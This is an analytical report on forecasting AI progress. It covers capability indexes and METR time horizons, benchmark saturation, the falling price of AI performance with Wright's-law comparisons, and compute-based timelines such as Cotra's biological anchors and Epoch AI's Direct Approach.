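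The intervals between ECI scores depend on the choice of the logistic curve σ. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. The logistic curve treats these as two equal steps in capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. On that linear scale the second step is only about two thirds as large as the first, so progress that is steady on the logistic scale appears to slow down. Lewis considers this a minor problem in practice, since the broad trend looks similar even when simple rankings replace the ECI scores.

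He is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. Many of them also test mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, at which reasoning models excel. The acceleration of 2024 might therefore come partly from changes in the tests.

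METR's tasks may have a similar flaw. Most of the shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up as models move from one collection to the other. The ECI and METR's horizons would then share a distortion, and their agreement about 2024 would be weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that showed no acceleration, is consistent with this explanation, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Within the longer tasks, METR's horizons kept doubling about every 100 days from 2024 to early 2026, but either a lasting effect of reasoning models or a one-off change of tasks would produce that steady fast pace.

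Lewis's objection to time horizons is different, because hours do have equal intervals. He argues that the time people need rises exponentially with the difficulty of a task. Suppose each step up in difficulty triples the time. If a model improves by one step a year, its horizon triples every year, even though it improves at a steady rate.

He adds that measuring ability in hours leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so a single upgrade would count as a greater advance than all previous AI research. Noise in the measurements exaggerates this case, but the problem arises with any exponential, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

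A single scale also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scores instead of one. By its estimates, models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### METR's case for human time

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) defended hours of human labour as the unit seven months before Lewis's essay. An eight-hour task takes a person twice as long as a four-hour one under any view of intelligence, and employers pay for labour by the hour. On this reading, the exponential describes which tasks models can do and doesn't depend on a theory of ability.

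This defence works for hours as a measure, but inferring economic value from hours is harder to justify. METR's note mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's chance of success. The note's author says he doesn't know why.

The unit also depends on who does the tasks. METR timed skilled professionals, and the best engineers would be faster. If they were twice as fast on every task, using their times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. If their advantage grew with the length of the task, the doubling time would change too.

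METR's time-horizon scale has some statistical support. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher compared several success curves by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results. The best predictions came from a version in which every model has the same slope β. The odds of success are then (h/t)^β, where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's length, so doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds by 2^β on every task. This makes doublings equal steps only in the odds of passing METR's tasks. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether such a scale captures ability even in people, since what set Isaac Newton apart is hard to express as a longer time horizon.

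Lewis's argument is strong against statements about capability in general, such as "AI is improving exponentially". It is weaker against forecasts of particular events, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change when a model first completes a given task.

The scale still matters for extrapolation, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. A forecaster can compare each scale's predictions with later results without deciding what intelligence is. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. A straight line through those two points, drawn in minutes, gives about one and a half hours for February 2026. A straight line through their logarithms gives 3.7 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Both forecasts were too low, but the logarithmic one was much closer. That is a reason to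 prefer the logarithmic scale for forecasting, even if it doesn't measure ability.

### Why a capped test produces an S-curve

Percentage scores are the riskiest scale for judging whether AI is slowing down. Suppose that capability rises at a constant rate g from a starting value C₀, so that C = C₀ + gt. Putting this into the ECI's formula for a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α gives

score(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αg(t − t\*))), where t\* = (D − C₀)/g

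This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point at t\*, the date when capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The score levels off even though capability growth never slows.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose through almost the whole curve in 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The scores between those dates in the following table are hypothetical and show what a steady rise in capability would have produced.

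| Date | Score with steadily rising capability | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | – |
| October 2025 | 18% | 13 points |
| January 2026 | 48% | 30 points |
| April 2026 | 79% | 31 points |
| July 2026 | 94% | 15 points |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 4 points |

In this example, capability rose by the same amount every quarter, but a forecaster who looked only at the scores in July 2026 would see that the quarterly gain had halved and might announce a slowdown.

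The two real scores are harder to compare because they come from different sets of problems. The launch version had 50 problems, and the corrected version that Epoch AI published in June 2026 had 43. That update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems can lower even a capable model's score, so part of the rise may come from the corrections.

The designers' choice of questions affects how quickly a score rises. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive to progress only within a narrow range of ability, so scores rise quickly and then level off. A wider mix of difficulty gives a slower rise over a longer period, with more noise at each level. Models reach the top of most benchmarks after one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

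Models of very different ability all score close to 0% on a test that is too hard and close to 100% on one that is too easy, so scores near either extreme do little to distinguish them. Ho and colleagues suspect that the ECI therefore overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well. Epoch AI has declared Tier 4 saturated, so finding out whether progress in mathematics is slowing will require harder problems.

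## Price curves and Wright's law applied to AI

Companies sell access to their AI models by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Forecasters can therefore track the price of a given level of AI performance over time, roughly as others did for solar panels. They agree that this price has fallen, but their estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year.

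### How to build a price curve

Epoch AI built a set of price curves from models released up to February 2025, in three steps.

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, such as the 64.8% that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 achieved on MMLU.

2. Go through the models in order of release and keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that reached it. The price is a weighted average, with three parts input tokens to one part output tokens.

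3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time. Its slope gives the yearly fall.

For GPT-3.5's score, the second step leaves seven prices.

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
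| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell 286-fold in 22 months, or about 22-fold a year between the end points. The fitted line gives about 16-fold a year. The price fell tenfold in the first three months, so starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 instead lowers the rate between the end points to about eightfold a year.

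The second step keeps only record lows, so the curve can never rise. If a company withdraws the cheapest model or raises its price, buyers pay more but the curve stays where it was.

Epoch AI repeated the procedure for many scores on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Using only prices since January 2024 raised the median to 200-fold. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell fastest. That trend is based on only four models released within seven months, over which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold annual rate assumes that the same pace would have continued for another five months.

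### Later estimates

Price per token can mislead if newer models use more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the price of running a whole benchmark from each model's token prices and the number of tokens it used. For the best-value models between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

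Epoch AI's newer estimate also covers the full cost of an answer. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that this cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked a different question: how have prices changed across the whole market, once the models' rising capability is taken into account? The main formula is

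log p = α + β·θ + δₜ

Here p is a model's list price per token, θ is its capability, estimated from many benchmarks much as in the ECI, and β is the extra price that buyers pay for capability. δₜ has a separate value for each month t, and its changes show how the price of constant capability moves. Between January 2025 and July 2026, δₜ fell by 0.51 a year, which means the price of constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%).

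Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, grouped models into market tiers and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| Estimate | What the price buys | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from the cheapest model at a fixed score | November 2021 to February 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| Epoch AI | The same | Since January 2024 | 200-fold (median) |
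| Roodman and Bye | An answer at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | A token from an economy model | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Token use explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price curves because they write so many tokens, and when it checked the cost of whole evaluations, the largest difference was between 200-fold and 400-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to token use, but also to a later starting date and almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The last two probably matter a good deal, since a single early price cut greatly changed the GPT-3.5 estimate.

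The rate of decline also depends on how long ago a performance level was first reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), but two years later it falls by only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). The generalised Moore's law assumes a constant percentage decline, so it doesn't describe any one level well, and the 13-fold average depends on how many new and old levels are in the data. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

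This may also explain why even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell so slowly. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell only 1.6-fold a year. That level was easy to reach, since 14 models exceeded it at the start and 268 did by July 2026. For a harder level, the 75th percentile, the lowest price fell 2.3-fold.

The largest difference in price declines is between the cheapest model and the market as a whole. Zhu calculates that an OECD index that also covers the wider market fell about 2.4-fold a year between March 2023 and January 2025, while Epoch AI's curves fell many times faster. The price curves better show what is technically possible, but most buyers don't use the cheapest model that could pass a particular test, so the market-wide figures are a better guide to what they pay for capability.

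Zhu's estimate is weakened by its dependence on how much better new models are than the ones they surpass. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model, and an index that follows each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the progress came from better models entering at prices similar to those of the models they surpassed. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the yearly price fall from 53% to 30%. Lewis's objection that scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them therefore applies to prices as well.

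Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. The test was weak because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and the data included only 14 of the 87 best-value models in Epoch AI's study. The result neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold figure.

A 2024 forecast by the venture capital firm a16z has held up fairly well. The firm estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. It expected costs to keep falling but warned that the pace might slow because some of the engineering savings might run out. The later figures of five- to tenfold and 13-fold show no clear slowdown for the cheapest models, but Zhu's market-wide index did not fall between January and July 2026. That pause may have been short, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks that summer, according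 to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These ratios compare yearly changes in the natural logarithm of price. A 13-fold yearly fall is a change of 2.56. Farmer and Lafond's estimate for DNA sequencing was 0.84, which would mean AI has become cheaper about three times as fast as sequencing.

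However, this compares AI's first few years with decades of the other technologies, including their slower periods. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch AI tracked AI prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years, while its series for computing stops in 2001 and the one for electricity in 1973.

### What counts as production

All of these curves relate price to time. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, and published attempts to apply it to AI are scarce. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) does so in passing, comparing an engineer who plans the training of a language model to one using Wright's curve, "with tokens in place of aircraft". Production here means the text that one model learns from, and the improvement is in that model's quality, which is closer to a pupil practising than to an industry learning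 to make something more cheaply.

The paper offers a reason for the shape of such curves. A learner who repeatedly meets similar situations improves exponentially. If many situations are rare, the learner masters the common ones early and takes longer and longer to meet the rest, which produces a power law like Wright's. This may help explain how models learn, but it doesn't predict what AI will cost.

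An industry-wide version of Wright's law could measure production in several ways. Token use grew more than 25-fold in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

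Sahal's formula turns each count into a learning rate. The table assumes that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year and that the running total grows as fast as the yearly figure, as it does under steady exponential growth. The figure for models trained is hypothetical.

| What counts as production | Growth per year | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 25-fold | 42% |
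| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 69% |
| Computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 84% |
| Models trained | 2-fold | 92% |

The same fall in price gives a learning rate from 42% to 92%, depending on how cumulative production is counted, and the price record does not show which count is right. As with solar panels, lower prices may also raise production, and Tom's Hardware attributes the surge in token use to lower prices.

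### An example with GPT-3.5

The 286-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level output can serve as an example, with tokens as the measure of production. If p₁ and p₂ are the first and last prices and cumulative tokens doubled d times between them, then

learning rate = 1 − (p₂/p₁)^(1/d)

The price ratio is 0.07/20 = 0.0035. If cumulative tokens grew 100-fold, they doubled 6.64 times, and each doubling multiplied the price by 0.0035^(1/6.64) = 0.43, which is a learning rate of 57%. No public count of tokens covers these 22 months, so the growth figures in the table are all assumptions.

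| Growth of cumulative tokens | Doublings, d | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 57% |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 43% |
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 35% |
| 3 million-fold | 21.5 | 23% |

The learning rate in the last row matches the 23% that Lafond and colleagues estimated for solar panels, but that row assumes token use grew three million-fold in 22 months. Growth that large is very unlikely, so by this measure AI prices fell more with each doubling than solar prices did. If token use grew 1,000-fold, AI's learning rate is about the same as the 44% for transistors.

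Uncertainty about the learning rate carries over into price forecasts. If cumulative tokens grow another tenfold, a learning rate of 57% implies a further 17-fold fall in price, while a rate of 43% implies a fall of less than sevenfold.

Early 2026 offers a rough test, because token use surged while Zhu's index stayed flat. If cumulative tokens grew fivefold over those seven months, a learning rate of 43% would have cut prices by about 73%. The interval around Zhu's result allows a fall of at most 17%. This counts against a simple version of Wright's law for market prices. It is weaker evidence about costs, since surging demand can keep prices up while costs continue to fall.

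### Prices and costs

Wright's law describes the cost of making something, but AI companies publish prices. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that, to win customers, providers with spare capacity were selling tokens for less than they cost to produce, and that the low prices may not last. By November 2026, however, Epoch AI was reporting that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of profit margins by examining open-weight models separately. Any company can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell somewhat more slowly than those of closed models, which suggests that shrinking margins account for part of the overall fall. In the middle range of GPQA Diamond scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly, while the price of open models did not. The researchers suspect that competition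 caused this drop too. However, open-weight providers can also sell at a loss, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of margins.

Changes in profit margins can distort a short price record much more than a long one. Suppose a company first charges three times its cost and later only half of it. That alone cuts the price sixfold, which would explain a large part of a fall measured over seven months. But prices that fall 13-fold a year for five years fall about 370,000-fold in total, and a sixfold cut is only 14% of that on a logarithmic scale. Most of the long-run decline must therefore have another source, such as better chips, smaller models and more efficient software.

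When a model is withdrawn, its customers have to switch to another, and the cheapest replacement with the same benchmark score may be worse at their actual work. Microsoft's small Phi 4 model matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond at less than a sixtieth of the price, but that doesn't mean it is equally good at everything people used GPT-4o for. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind, which would make the price of a given score fall faster than the price of useful work.

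### New levels of performance

A price curve starts only once some model has reached the chosen score, so it can't be used to predict when a higher score will become possible. While the price of reaching a given score has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, and that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per run. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy also fell, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The cost of training frontier language models has meanwhile risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

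Price curves are more useful for estimating how long a new ability will stay expensive. Suppose a model first does a task at a cost of $3,000. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $18 after two years. If it instead followed the pattern that Roodman and Bye found, falling fast at first and then steadily more slowly, it would be about $9.

High prices may not delay automation much. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that the cost per task has risen mainly because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as humans on tasks at their 50% time horizon, the task length at which they fail half the time, and that this share hasn't grown as the horizon has lengthened. An employer would also have to pay someone to find and correct the failures.

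## Forecasting AI from compute, spending and algorithmic progress

Some forecasters predict when AI will gain a new ability by estimating how much computation, or compute, a developer would need to train a model with that ability. They then extrapolate to when a developer could afford that much.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them in 2020. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so forecasters combine three inputs into a quantity called effective compute:

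E(t) = S(t)·Q(t)·A(t)

Effective compute is the product S·Q·A, where S is the money spent on the largest training run, Q is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, set to 1 in a base year. If these inputs grow by constant factors s, q and a each year, effective compute grows by a factor of G = s·q·a each year and takes ln M / ln G years to rise M-fold. Suppose each year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP, and algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient. Then G is 4.2, and a thousandfold gain takes 4.8 years.

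The forecast date is when E reaches R, the compute the new ability would require with the base year's algorithms. E comes from ordinary trend extrapolation, but there is no past data for R.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written while she worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to count the computation that produced it. The table gives her six answers, as Epoch AI summarises them.

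| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same computing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
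| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. For the three horizon anchors, she used the formula

training FLOP = F·H·K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs while processing as much as a person processes in one second. Her central value was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), and K·P^α is the number of pieces of experience a network of that size needs. H is the length of each piece in seconds, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. This "effective horizon" describes training and differs from METR's time horizon.

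For the medium anchor, H is typically about 30,000 seconds, or eight hours. The median in the table then implies about 10¹⁴ pieces of experience, since 10¹⁶ × 3×10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3×10³⁴. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and varying H alone across its plausible range changes the requirement by a factor of a billion. A model that answers customer service calls might learn from feedback on a few words at a time, but skills that evolution shaped over generations might need feedback over years.

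Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending to surge until 2025, then double every two years. Combined, the three trends give growth of about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. She also set limits, such as capping spending on one training run at 1% of the largest country's GDP.

The model gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

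### Which assumption failed

In February 2026 Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with later data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on John Crox's 2025 review of a related model by Tom Davidson. The review used Epoch AI's measurements and projections. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but she had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. By Alexander's account, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the expected 3.6-fold.

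On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 are lower than Alexander's 3.6-fold rate. Using Cotra's rates widens the gap, and algorithmic progress then accounts for a little over half of it.

The following table shows how such errors change a forecast date. The calculation starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and takes the medium anchor as the requirement, a 300-billion-fold increase. It leaves out the early surge in spending and the limits on growth that Cotra assumes.

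| Growth of effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for the expected rate) | 21 | 2041 |
| 5.6-fold (Cotra's rates with threefold algorithmic progress) | 15 | 2035 |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 14 years. This fits Alexander's view that one bad estimate did most of the damage.

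Cotra's estimate rested mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the 2012 model, to match its accuracy, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim directly at a goal that nobody has reached, whereas image classification has a clear test. The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment should have gone in the other direction. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without Cotra's adjustment, a halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

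Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had focused on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. With a range wide enough to include threefold progress, the model would have given early dates a probability much higher than 8%.

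A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that the cause was instead social pressure to reach a respectable date. If so, a better estimate of one input would only have led Cotra to adjust others. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had used practically the only study of its kind. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision had shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so she did have room to choose, but neither argument settles the matter.

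Another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, criticised the requirement itself in a comment Alexander featured in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To judge how far AI fell short of the brain, Cotra had compared artificial devices with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. At the rate of progress Cotra assumed, algorithms improve about 250-fold in 20 years, so a requirement meant for 2020 algorithms could be wrong by at least that much.

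So far, only the growth rates in these forecasts have been tested against what happened. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research, the forecast date moved to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but those expectations are also forecasts, so the match doesn't confirm the date.

### The Direct Approach

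In 2023 Epoch AI replaced the brain with a measurement of language models. Its Direct Approach uses a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data:

L = L₀ + a·N^(−α) + b·T^(−β)

L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, T is the amount of training text, and a, b, α and β come from experiments. L₀ is the error even a perfect model would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The excess, L − L₀, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's writing from a person's.

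Epoch AI reasoned that a model could do scientific research if nobody could tell its papers from real ones. A typical paper is about 5,600 tokens long. In Epoch AI's median estimate, human judges need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge to tell the difference, so a model that can fool the ideal judge for about 106 tokens can fool people for a whole paper. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to make the model's excess error small enough to do this.

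The factor of 53 came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and the researchers called it perhaps their most subjective input. They also regarded the result as an upper bound, since good reasoning may be achievable with less compute than imitating text requires. They therefore moved every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, which lowered a requirement of 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰.

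In August 2023 the model's median date for transformative AI was 2036. Within months of publication, several revisions, including higher estimates for spending growth and algorithmic progress, moved the median to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. The formula stayed the same, so the shift shows how sensitive the method is to its inputs. Epoch AI presents these dates as what the trends imply, not as its overall view.

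### Forecasters who expected slower growth

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Some questions matched inputs to the two models. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, put the answers into Epoch AI's model.

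| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training spending per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The forecasters argued that training costs had been stable for years and that recent growth was unsustainable.

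A companion analysis, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), did the same with Cotra's model, and the superforecasters' answers moved its median to about 2090. The date is later because they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years. Slower algorithmic progress can't be the reason here, because they expected the computation needed for a fixed result to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra did.

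The median superforecaster expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but OpenAI had probably already spent about $50 million on GPT-4 before the tournament closed. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high, at more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. Nobody can yet check the tournament's forecast growth rates, which run to 2050, but growth in the early years has been far higher. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

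The superforecasters probably didn't believe either model. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and Cotra's model gave about 35%. When asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75%. Part of the difference comes from the survey's definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. Their answers were also inconsistent, because they put the chance of such growth by 2100 at only 3%.

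### Computing and researchers

The models so far include researchers only indirectly, through algorithmic progress. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, gave them a term of their own. They used a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. In a competitive market, 1 − α equals the share of an industry's income that goes to its employees. American research and development firms pay out about 80%, so α is 0.2. The growth rate of output is then

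g_Y = g_A + 0.2·g_K + 0.8·g_L

Computing power doubled about every two years, or half a doubling a year. Multiplying that by 0.2 gives a tenth of a doubling a year, so computing alone would double output every ten years. AI papers and patents grew at this rate over several decades. That leaves little of their growth to attribute to the rising number of researchers, which should also have raised output.

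Under the formula, doubling computing power raises output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. But the 80% share for researchers comes from research firms in general, and companies that train frontier models probably spend a larger share on computing.

The formula also fits papers better than performance. An index of AI benchmark scores doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing rose, which their data don't capture. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

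### Current estimates of the inputs

Epoch AI estimates that compute in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, somewhat faster than the 3.6-fold in Crox's comparison. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more. The threefold figure that Alexander used is near the bottom, and other forecasters guess about sixfold. The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. It tracks the training compute needed to reach each of several capability levels. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and 60-fold in a weighted average across levels. The author expects about 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

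"Catch-up" progress helps later developers cheaply match capability levels that some model has already reached. Forecasts of new abilities need to estimate progress at the frontier, which may be much slower.

The table shows how many years a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take.

| Algorithmic progress per year | If training compute grows 5-fold a year | If it grows 2.5-fold a year |
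|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The supply of chips could slow the growth of training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If training runs grow fivefold a year while total computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the total doubles every year. A run that used 5% of the total would need 80% four years later. Epoch AI judged in a 2025 report on AI in 2030 that training could keep growing until then, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, but it can't keep growing fivefold a year for long once the largest run uses most of the computing power available to it.

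In the table, a twentyfold disagreement about algorithmic progress only about halves the waiting time, and it may matter even less. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will improve by as much again as it did over the past two years. That past gain took 225 times more effective compute if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, and 6,400 times more if it grew 80-fold. If growth continues at the same rate, the next gain takes two years under either estimate, because the higher estimate raises both the compute required and the speed of reaching it. The disagreement changes the date only when the requirement is set independently of past growth, such as by an estimate of the brain's computation.

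The boundary between compute and algorithmic progress is also blurred. Engineers must work hard to keep ever larger clusters of ever faster chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if they succeed, the chips run at the same percentage of their top speed as before, so an outsider records more compute but no algorithmic progress. Such errors cancel when a forecaster multiplies the two inputs, provided both estimates come from the same accounts.

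### Why training compute became a weaker guide

Until 2024, forecasters could rank most leading models fairly well by training compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but it performed better on most tests. OpenAI had put more effort into training GPT-5 to reason, and reasoning models also use more computation on each answer. A forecast based on physical training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

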